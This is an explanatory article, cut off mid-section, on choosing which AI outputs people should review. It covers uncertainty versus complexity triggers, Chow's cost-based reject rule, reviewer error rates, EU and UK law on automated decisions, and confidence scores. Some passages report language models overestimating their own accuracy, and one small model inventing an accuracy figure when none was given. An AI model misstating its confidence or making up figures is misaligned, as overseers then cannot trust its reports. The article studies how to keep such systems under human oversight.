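# When people should review AI outputs: triggers based on uncertainty, and how to retire review rules that no longer help

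## Why task complexity is a weak trigger for human review

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system has produced and can change or reject it. For example, a doctor might read a model's finding before it enters a patient's record. Checking every output would cancel the savings from automation, so organisations have to choose which ones to check. A *review rule* is a standing instruction on which AI outputs a person must check, and when. The *trigger* is the condition in the rule that sends an output to a person, such as "the letter has more than four pages". *Escalation* means sending an output to a person instead of letting it take effect automatically.

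An organisation with no written rule for when people should review AI outputs in effect lets everything pass without review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) observes that every action of an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps, using tools) contains an implicit escalation decision, because the agent could have stopped to ask.

A person can review an AI output before it takes effect, while the work is still going on, or afterwards. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes review before the output takes effect. An agent searches a patient's record to determine, for example, whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and the hospital either accepts the finished answer or escalates it to a clinician. Review during the work is more like a handover. In *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer,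 a stronger agent takes control after the first step at which measured uncertainty crosses a limit. It receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps, and a person could take its place. Review afterwards comes too late to stop the output, but it can still lead to a correction, and it shows how many errors get through.

Putting a person at one of these points does not guarantee a review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it.

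Task complexity is the first trigger that comes to mind. Under this trigger, people review long documents, tasks with many steps, and anything an experienced employee would find hard, on the assumption that AI goes wrong on the same tasks that people find hard.

### What a trigger should track

The decision to review an output should depend on *genuine uncertainty*, which is the chance that the output is wrong given the information the system had when it produced it. Because any single output is either right or wrong, this chance is the share of cases the system gets wrong among all the inputs it cannot distinguish from one another.

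Suppose a claimant writes that an accident happened on 03/04/2026, and the letter doesn't show whether the day or month comes first. If the model always reads such dates as 3 April, but a third of the writers meant 4 March, each of those outputs has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, even if the letter is short and the model is good. A reviewer can do no better from the letter alone, but probably could with the claim file. *LEASH* addresses a closely related problem, ambiguous instructions, and uses separate escalation gates for that ambiguity and for the likelihood that the agent fails during the task.

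People often use three other quantities in place of genuine uncertainty: the confidence a model reports, the difficulty of the task for a person (which is what complexity rules measure), and the stakes, meaning the harm an error would do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separate these in their model of the decision. The agent has a true probability of being correct and its own estimate of that probability, while the organisation faces the cost of a wrong output and the cost of a person's time. The agent escalates when its estimate falls below a threshold set by the two costs. Difficulty for a person enters this model only through the cost of the reviewer's time. A harder case takes longer to review, so difficulty counts against escalation.

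The differences show up once the quantities come apart, as they do in the following cases.

AI systems can be reliable at complex tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that they quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. A rule that requires human review of complex tasks would send all of this work to people, who are slower at it.

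AI agents can be unreliable at simple tasks. OSWorld is a set of tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. Its developers traced 75% of the failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Those agents are old now, but a list of complex tasks would not have included clicking a button.

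DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. They inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no outside information on that accuracy. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. None of these models is at today's frontier, so the share may have changed, but a trigger that takes reported confidence at face value will miss errors that a model makes when it is overconfident.

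One task in the same study was to predict which of two films a user would rate more highly. A model may do little better than chance at this, but an error only means the user watches a film they enjoy less. Sending these predictions to a reviewer would take time better spent on loan applications.

### An insurer's 10,000 letters

This example and its numbers are invented. An insurer receives 10,000 claim letters a month. A model extracts the policy number, accident date, amount claimed and a few other fields from each letter, and the payment system acts on them. The model makes errors on 400 of the letters (4%). It also gives each output a *confidence score*, a number meant to track the chance that the output is correct. The insurer's staff can review 2,000 letters a month before the payment system acts on the data.

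Under a complexity rule, staff review the 2,000 longest letters, which contain 100 errors. Under an uncertainty rule, they review the 2,000 letters with the lowest scores, which contain 260. Reviewers miss some errors. The share they detect among the letters they review is the *catch rate*, which is 60% in this example. The number of errors caught is the number of letters reviewed, times their error rate, times the catch rate. This gives 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 60 for the complexity rule and 2,000 × 0.13 × 0.6 = 156 for the uncertainty rule. Reviewing 2,000 letters chosen at random gives a baseline for both.

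| Letters reviewed (2,000 of 10,000) | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that take effect | Error rate in the 8,000 unreviewed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by lot | 80 | 48 | 352 | 4.0% |
| The longest | 100 | 60 | 340 | 3.75% |
| The lowest-scoring | 260 | 156 | 244 | 1.75% |

The complexity rule catches 12 more errors a month than random selection would. Reviewers read about 33 letters for every error they catch under this rule, compared with 13 under the uncertainty rule. This comparison understates the complexity rule's disadvantage because it counts every review as equal work, even though long letters take longer to read.

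The figure of 260 depends on an assumption about how good the score is, and a bad score would not reach it. The number of reviews a system needs depends on how well its score distinguishes its errors from its correct outputs. This is why equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review, as Chatrath and colleagues found.

### What length does predict

Still, a serious argument for using complexity as a trigger is that many tasks are chains of dependent steps, so mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten such steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred only about 37% of the time.

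METR's measurements bear this out for software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, which ranged from picking out a file in a few seconds to projects of many hours. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each. When they regressed the success rate on the logarithm of the human time, the fit had an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. They describe each agent by a curve that amounts to

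p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, and β the steepness of the decline. The remaining term, h, is the agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. In other words, multiplying the length of a task by about five turned a fairly dependable agent into a coin toss.

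Later rounds rest on the same relation. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. These figures predate a March correction that affected METR's estimates. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

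Length also has practical advantages. An organisation knows it before the model starts, can measure it easily, and doesn't have to rely on the model's own report. If the model is badly overconfident, page count might well be a better trigger than its confidence score.

But METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls a task long only if it is coherent work that nobody could easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a ten-million-word text is not a long task either, because many people could share the work. A nine-page claim letter is more like that search than a chain of dependent steps, since the policy number on page one does not depend on the amount on page nine. METR met a similar problem with tests of video understanding, where video length correlated too weakly with difficulty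 to yield a time horizon.

Task length matters much less across office work than it does in software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers with experience of the job to rate AI responses to more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and collected over 60,000 ratings. A response succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. Overall, 60% of responses succeeded, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. In roughly half of the job families, the effect of length was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The kind of work made a larger difference, with success rates ranging from 49.8% in legal tasks to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair.

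A complexity rule works better the more steeply errors rise with length. The insurer's long letters have an error rate of 5% and the rest 3.75%, so the odds of an error are 1.35 times as high in the long ones. The slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate implies a factor of 1.31 for a tenfold increase in length, so by that measure the example does not understate how well complexity predicts errors. On METR's software tasks, the corresponding factor is around 7. If extraction errors rose that steeply, and the 2,000 longest letters were ten times as long as the others, they would contain roughly 250 of the 400 errors, and the complexity rule would nearly match the uncertainty rule. An insurer can check how steeply its own errors rise by comparing the error rates of long and short letters in its records.

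Even in METR's data, task length barely predicts difficulty over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Length predicted difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes it made little difference: a 30-minute task was hardly any harder for the systems than a 2-minute one. Reading a claim letter and typing out its fields also takes minutes, so length may be a poor guide to difficulty there too, although METR's tasks are software tasks.

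Tasks of similar length differ widely in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. If a person reviewed every task in that range, about a third of the reviews would be of tasks the agent never gets wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the full data. If length alone determined the chance of success and repeated runs were independent, all of a system's runs on a given task would agree in about 60% of cases. They agreed in 83%, so something about the task other than its length was affecting the outcome.

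Tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, partly because of what Kwa and colleagues call messiness, which covers features such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the work. At equal length, models did worse on the messier tasks. The type of work also matters. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives internal OpenAI figures for October 2026, in which agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Success was therefore 11 points lower when the length doubled, but differed by 54 points between those two types of work. This comparison is rough, because the types may also differ in length and OpenAI is reporting on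 its own systems.

An organisation would also have trouble taking a cut-off, such as "review everything over two hours", from METR's charts. How long a task takes depends on who does it. In one of the experiments by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so overstate the length of task that agents can manage in real work. His piece is a polemic, but METR's own finding on messiness is consistent with his argument. METR's horizons also describe success rates of 50% and 80%, while the insurer's model is right 96% of the time and its managers want to know which letters it gets wrong. METR says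 that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The average error rate for long letters doesn't show which ones the model is likely to get wrong. If 100 letters in a group of 2,000 have errors, each letter may have had the same 5% chance of error, in which case no trigger could choose better within the group. Or the model may always get 1,900 of them right and the other 100 wrong, in which case a good enough score would send a person 100 letters instead of 2,000. Length doesn't distinguish between these cases. An insurer that predicts errors from its past letters can still include page count alongside document type, scan legibility and the model's score, and give it the weight the records support. A nine-page typed letter with a high score would then usually pass, while the two-line note dated 03/04/2026 would go to a clerk with access to the claim file.

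## When a review is worth its cost, and when it is required anyway

In the insurer's example, the uncertainty rule catches 156 errors a month and the complexity rule catches 60. Whether 2,000 reviews a month is too many or too few also depends on how much a review costs and how much an error costs. A review is worth its cost if the average loss it prevents is greater than that cost. The law also requires some reviews that would fail this test.

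### Chow's rule

The calculation goes back to machines that read printed characters. When a character is smudged, such a machine can guess or reject it and leave it for a person. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and used them to work out the best recognition system. His 1970 paper set out what is now called Chow's rule, under which the machine rejects a case if even the most probable answer isn't probable enough. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a later paper on such systems, credits Chow's 1970 work with the cost-based model behind the rule. In human review of AI outputs, rejecting a case means escalating it.

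Let p be the chance that an output is correct, c the cost of reviewing it, and L the loss if a wrong output takes effect. Suppose for now that the reviewer is perfect, so they catch every error and never damage a correct output. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With a review, the organisation pays c and loses nothing else. The review therefore pays when

(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as

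p < 1 − c/L

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, the value below which an output goes to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold gives a lower expected cost than any other if the estimate of p is accurate.

Suppose a review costs the insurer $4 in staff time, and an error that takes effect costs $200 on average in wrong payments, complaints and corrections. The threshold is 1 − 4/200 = 0.98, so if the reviewer catches and fixes every error, the insurer should review every letter with more than a 2% chance of error. A letter with p = 0.90 has an expected loss of $20, five times the cost of the review. At p = 0.99 the expected loss is $2, so the review would cost more than it saves.

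The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to L, so an insurer that can't put a dollar figure on an error can instead decide how many letters it would be willing to review to prevent one. If it would review 50, the threshold is again 0.98.

The rule also doesn't need an exact value of p for every output. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which rejecting a case costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The system should then answer whenever the probability of its answer exceeds 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, the insurer can mistake 0.70 for 0.85 without harm because both letters go to a person anyway, but mistaking 0.95 for 0.99 matters because the threshold lies between them.

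### Reviewers who miss errors and reviewers who make them

Reviewers miss some errors. An organisation can measure their catch rate, d, by placing known errors among the outputs under review. A review then prevents an average loss of (1 − p)dL, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(dL). With the insurer's catch rate of 60%, the threshold is 1 − 4/120, or about 0.967. If its reviewers caught only 10% of errors, the threshold would be 1 − 4/20 = 0.80.

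Fewer reviews are therefore worth doing when reviewers catch fewer errors. For a letter with a 10% chance of error, a $4 review prevents an expected loss of $20 if the reviewer catches every error, $12 at a catch rate of 60%, and only $2 at 10%. At a catch rate of 2%, the threshold falls to zero, and reviewing even a letter that is certain to be wrong would save no more than the review costs.

When reviewers are missing errors, improving the reviews is usually worth more than adding reviews. Among the 2,000 lowest-scoring letters, which contain 260 errors, raising the catch rate from 10% to 60% would catch another 130 errors, which would be worth $26,000. The insurer could therefore spend up to $13 more on each review to get that improvement.

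Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs, for example by mistyping a policy number that the model had read correctly. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the risk that reviewers introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise". If f is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer spoils, and a spoiled output costs as much as any other error, a review pays when

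(1 − p)dL − pfL > c

The threshold is then (d − c/L)/(d + f). With d = 0.6 and f = 0.5%, it is 0.58/0.605, or about 0.959.

| Reviewer | Catch rate (d) | Spoil rate (f) | Threshold | Review pays if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Insurer's reviewers | 60% | 0 | 0.967 | 3.3% |
| The same, with some spoiling | 60% | 0.5% | 0.959 | 4.1% |
| Weak | 10% | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |

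Even a spoil rate of 0.5% matters, because it applies to every correct letter and nearly all letters are correct. In 1,000 letters with an error rate of 4%, reviewers catch 24 of the 40 wrong letters but spoil about 5 of the 960 correct ones, which cancels a fifth of the benefit.

A study of radiologists gives some idea of how large f can be. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, reports that they overrode an AI tool on about 2% of more than 32,000 scans and were right nearly nine times in ten, so wrong overrides made up a little over 0.2% of all scans. These figures don't give the catch rate, which also depends on how many of the tool's errors the radiologists accepted.

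We can use these costs to compare the insurer's review rules in dollars a month. The last two columns show the value of the errors caught minus the cost of the reviews and of any spoiled letters.

| Letters reviewed | Cost of reviews | Value of errors caught | Net gain, no spoiling | Net gain, f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drawn by lot | $8,000 | $9,600 | $1,600 | −$320 |
| The 2,000 longest | $8,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $2,100 |
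| The 2,000 lowest-scoring | $8,000 | $31,200 | $23,200 | $21,460 |
| All 10,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 | $8,000 | −$1,600 |

Reviewing every letter would catch the most errors, but even with enough staff to do so, the insurer would gain much less than by reviewing only the 2,000 lowest-scoring ones. Reviewing the other 8,000 would cost $32,000 and save $16,800 by catching 60% of their 140 errors.

Chow had found this pattern of diminishing returns in general form. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies his result to quantum measurement, explains that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold. This means the last case worth rejecting has a chance of error exactly at the break-even point. For the insurer, that point is 3.3%, leaving spoiling aside. The letters it reviews have an average error rate of 13%, but some may have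 a chance of error below 3.3%, and reviewing those loses money. Some of the 8,000 unreviewed letters may also be above 3.3%, even though their average is 1.75%, and someone should have checked those.

### When the estimate or the threshold is off

This all assumes that the organisation knows p, but in practice it has only a score that estimates p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model's estimate is too high by a fixed amount, the effective threshold falls by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Suppose the insurer's score is five points too high. A letter with a true p of 0.93 then scores 0.98 and passes without review, although a $4 review would have prevented an expected loss of $8.40. If the score were five points too low, a letter with a true p of 0.98 would score 0.93 and be reviewed, and the insurer would spend $4 to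 prevent an expected loss of $2.40.

Errors in the score may also differ between kinds of output. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. If the insurer's model were overconfident on handwritten letters but accurate on typed ones, a higher threshold for handwriting would correct for that.

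An organisation can also let the model decide when to escalate, but the model then applies its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often they escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Two models escalated more than half the time whatever the stated accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

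In another test, the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. This alone raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 62.0% to only 63.9%. Letting it reason at length as well brought the share to 78.8%. The researchers then trained the model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But when they withheld the accuracy figure, it made one up and got only about 84% of decisions right. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. Still, comparing p with a threshold takes one line of code outside the model, and the organisation can then change the cost figures without retraining anything.

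### Large and irreversible losses

Both c and L can vary between outputs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case. If a nine-page letter takes twice as long to review as the average one, reviewing it costs $8 and its threshold drops from 0.967 to 0.933. A two-line note that costs $2 to review has a threshold of 0.983.

The loss usually varies much more than the cost of a review. At $4 a review and a catch rate of 60%, the insurer's threshold would be 0.833 for an error that costs $40, 0.997 for one that costs $2,000, and 0.9997 for one that costs $20,000. A review is not worth doing for errors that cost less than about $6.67.

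As L grows, the threshold approaches 1, and at some point the score stops being useful. The threshold for a $20,000 error allows an error rate of 1 in 3,000. To be 95% confident that outputs with a given score meet this standard, the insurer would have to check about 9,000 of them and find no errors. That is almost as many letters as it handles in a month, and most of those would have other scores. Since the insurer can't show that any score is high enough to skip review, it might as well send every letter where an error would be this costly to a person. This is a trigger based on stakes, such as "a person approves every payment over $20,000", and it doesn't use the score.

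For this kind of rule, the insurer should look at the payment about to go out. The rule then catches a $400 claim that the model misreads as $40,000, but if the model misreads a $40,000 claim as $400, the payment passes and the insurer depends on the claimant to complain.

L is larger when an error can't be reversed. An overpayment that the insurer can recover with a phone call costs a few dollars, but if the money has gone to a stranger who has closed the account, the insurer loses all of it. Reviewing afterwards can reduce the first loss but not the second, so irreversible actions need a review before they take effect. For AI agents, these actions might include deleting records, sending messages and making purchases. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, with responses due by 20 November. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the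 ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to what an agent can do with personal data, and cites human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging practice.

High stakes don't justify every review, however, because reviewers' mistakes can be expensive too. If a spoiled output costs as much as any other error, the threshold can't rise above d/(d + f), which is about 0.992 for the insurer. Suppose a letter with $20,000 at stake has p = 0.9995. The chance that the model is wrong and the reviewer notices is 0.03%, but the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output is 0.5%, so a review would make a $20,000 error more likely.

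The solution is to limit what a reviewer can do alone. If reviewers can hold a payment but not edit it, a mistaken intervention delays the payment instead of making it wrong. If the delay costs M, a review is worth its cost when (1 − p)dL − pfM > c. When M is $20, the threshold for a $20,000 error rises back to about 0.9997.

### Losses that should not have a price

Putting a price on wrongly denying someone a right or a livelihood is harder to defend than putting a $200 price on a payment error. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations of drivers' accounts. CNIL, the French authority that worked with the Dutch authority on the case, says in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber deactivated accounts without any human intervention, temporarily on suspicion of fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings.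 Drivers with a blocked account could no longer earn money on the platform.

Part of the objection is about whose losses count. A wrong suspension may cost a platform very little, since another driver takes the trip, but it may cost the suspended driver a month's rent. An organisation can address this by including other people's losses in L.

An expected-cost rule adds up gains and losses across people, so a large enough saving in staff time can justify wrongly suspending a few drivers. A driver could reasonably object that other people's convenience is no reason to deny them a hearing. A hearing also lets the driver explain and learn the reasons for the decision, which is worth something even if the decision was right. The rule gives a hearing no value unless it corrects a wrong decision.

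But refusing to put a price on a wrongful denial doesn't remove the trade-off. An organisation that employs ten reviewers instead of twenty has already limited what it will spend to prevent one. If it treated L as infinite for every such case, it would also have no way to decide which cases deserve more of the reviewers' time, and a catch rate of 60% would still let 40% of the errors through.

It seems best to have a person decide all of these cases, whatever the score, and to use expected cost to choose which other cases to review. The organisation can still use p and L to decide how much time each mandatory review should get. Data protection law takes a similar approach. The finding against Uber rests on the absence of human intervention, not on how many of the suspensions were wrong. An organisation also shouldn't simply add the expected fine to L, since that would treat breaking the law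 as one more affordable cost.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* includes denial of credit or insurance among the significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even where an exception applies, the organisation needs safeguards such as human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Article 22 applies regardless of how likely the decision is to be correct.

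Adding a person to the process doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, EU guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful and more than a token gesture. National Law Review adds that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough.

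The Court of Justice of the EU took this further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company can therefore fall under Article 22 for supplying a score, even though someone else makes the formal decision.

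Uber has appealed the fine, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Its spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as reported in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The EU may also change Article 22, which is currently a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Commission has proposed replacing that structure, which the campaign group EDRi (2026) opposes. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a compromise that keeps it. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise also clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with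 the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 applies until the two agree on a new text.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. The person who oversees such a system must be able to understand and question its output, and to disregard, override or reverse it. This is mainly a requirement on how the system works and who oversees it. It doesn't generally oblige anyone to check each output, so an organisation could use an uncertainty trigger to decide which outputs to review. An exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although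 the Act allows some exemptions for policing and border control.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament and Council agreed the Omnibus in May (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it became law in the summer. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Extracting data from claim letters is probably not high-risk under the Act, but setting prices for life and health insurance is.

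### What UK law requires

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with the more permissive Articles 22A to 22D, and most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most legal grounds, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

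The new articles, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, define a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, subject to Parliament's approval.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including data about health. A significant decision that uses it can be solely automated in only two cases. Either the person has given explicit consent, or the decision meets a condition of substantial public interest and is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This could affect the insurer, because letters about accidents often describe injuries.

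The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May, so the details may change. Under the draft, set out in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should:

- assess the decision at a point where they can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
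- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Where human review is required, a person should review every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record their involvement. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

By the same reasoning, if a company uses an uncertainty trigger to review the 20% of decisions with the lowest confidence scores, the other 80% are still solely automated, however reliable they are. The company must either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or provide the safeguards for those it doesn't review.

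When the ICO looked at automated recruitment tools, it found employers making solely automated decisions, though most of them believed their tools only supported human decisions. In one case described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool labelled candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager looked closely at the green ones but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked to make each one. Employers must now either review every candidate properly or apply the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

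The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027, but once it does, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

The insurer's obligations depend largely on what counts as a decision. Under the ICO's draft, automatically applying a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't a decision by the system. Copying a policy number from a letter probably isn't one either. Refusing a claim because the extracted accident date falls outside the policy period may well be one, and the ICO mentions denial of insurance when it explains what makes an effect significant. The cautious choice is to send every proposed refusal to a claims handler who reads the letter itself and can approve the claim. This takes staff time on top of the 2,000 reviews a month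 for extraction errors. Automatic payments can also be significant decisions, so claimants who think the amount is wrong still need a way to reach a person.

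## Which confidence scores tell right answers from wrong ones

The insurer's uncertainty rule depends on how well it estimates p, the chance that an output is correct, except for decisions that the law requires a person to review anyway. A language model writes its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each token given the text before it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that this process doesn't give the probability that the whole answer is correct. An organisation has to build a confidence score from something else.

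### How to compute a score

The cheapest score reuses the token probabilities. The usual formula takes their geometric mean over the N tokens of the answer:

score = exp( (1/N) × Σ log P(token | text before it) )

If a model writes an accident date in three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, the score is their geometric mean, about 0.83. Averaging can hide an uncertain token. A ten-token policy number with one digit at 0.5 and the rest near 1 still scores about 0.93, even though that digit was close to a guess. The probabilities also reflect wording, so the score drops when the model splits probability between "3 April" and "April 3", even though both are the same date. An organisation can compute this score only if its provider returns token probabilities, and some don't.

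Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one. It works with any model and takes very little extra compute. But the model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, so the number may depend as much on the prompt's wording as on how likely the answer is to be correct.

A third method runs the model several times on the same input, with some randomness, and measures how often the answers agree. Simple matching fails when the same answer comes in different forms, such as "$1,200" and "1200 dollars". *Semantic entropy* solves this by grouping the answers by meaning. If q is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is −Σ q log q, and a low entropy counts as high confidence. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If eight mean $1,200 and two mean $7,200, the entropy is 0.50. Ten different amounts give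 2.30.

Agreement also works with any model, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Agreement can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, so a very consistent model can look more reliable than it is. If the model always reads the ambiguous date 03/04/2026 as 3 April, all ten samples agree, even when the claimant meant 4 March.

The fourth option is to use a language model as a judge. In a separate call, the same model or another one reads the letter and the extracted data and returns a probability that the data are correct. This method needs only text, but it adds one call per output, and the judge has its own biases.

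Finally, an organisation can train a classifier on past outputs that it knows to be right or wrong. One version uses the model's *hidden states*, the internal numbers that the model computes at each token. This requires access to the model itself, which rules out most commercial services. Another version uses only the input and output text. Unlike the other methods, both versions need a supply of checked outputs.

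### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely scores match the share of outputs that are correct. If a score is well calibrated, about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, an analyst groups outputs by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives 0.5.

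Three invented scores for the insurer's 10,000 letters show the difference. The first gives every letter 0.96, the share of letters the model gets right. The second gives 0.87 to 2,000 letters, of which 260 are wrong, and 0.9825 to the other 8,000, of which 140 are wrong. The third splits the letters into the same two groups but gives them 0.70 and 0.90.

| Score | Value for the 2,000 letters | Value for the other 8,000 | Calibration error | Errors found by reviewing the 2,000 lowest-scoring, at a catch rate of 60% |
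|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 48 (no better than drawing lots) |
| Informative | 0.87 | 0.9825 | 0 | 156 |
| Informative, badly scaled | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 156 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless as a trigger, because any threshold either passes every letter or sends every letter to a person. The insurer's break-even threshold of 0.967 would send them all to a person. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models that state a constant confidence equal to their overall accuracy. Such a model has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

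The badly scaled score would also send every letter to review at a threshold of 0.967, because both of its values are below it. But it ranks the letters in the same order as the informative score, so the insurer can correct the scale.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts:

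Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

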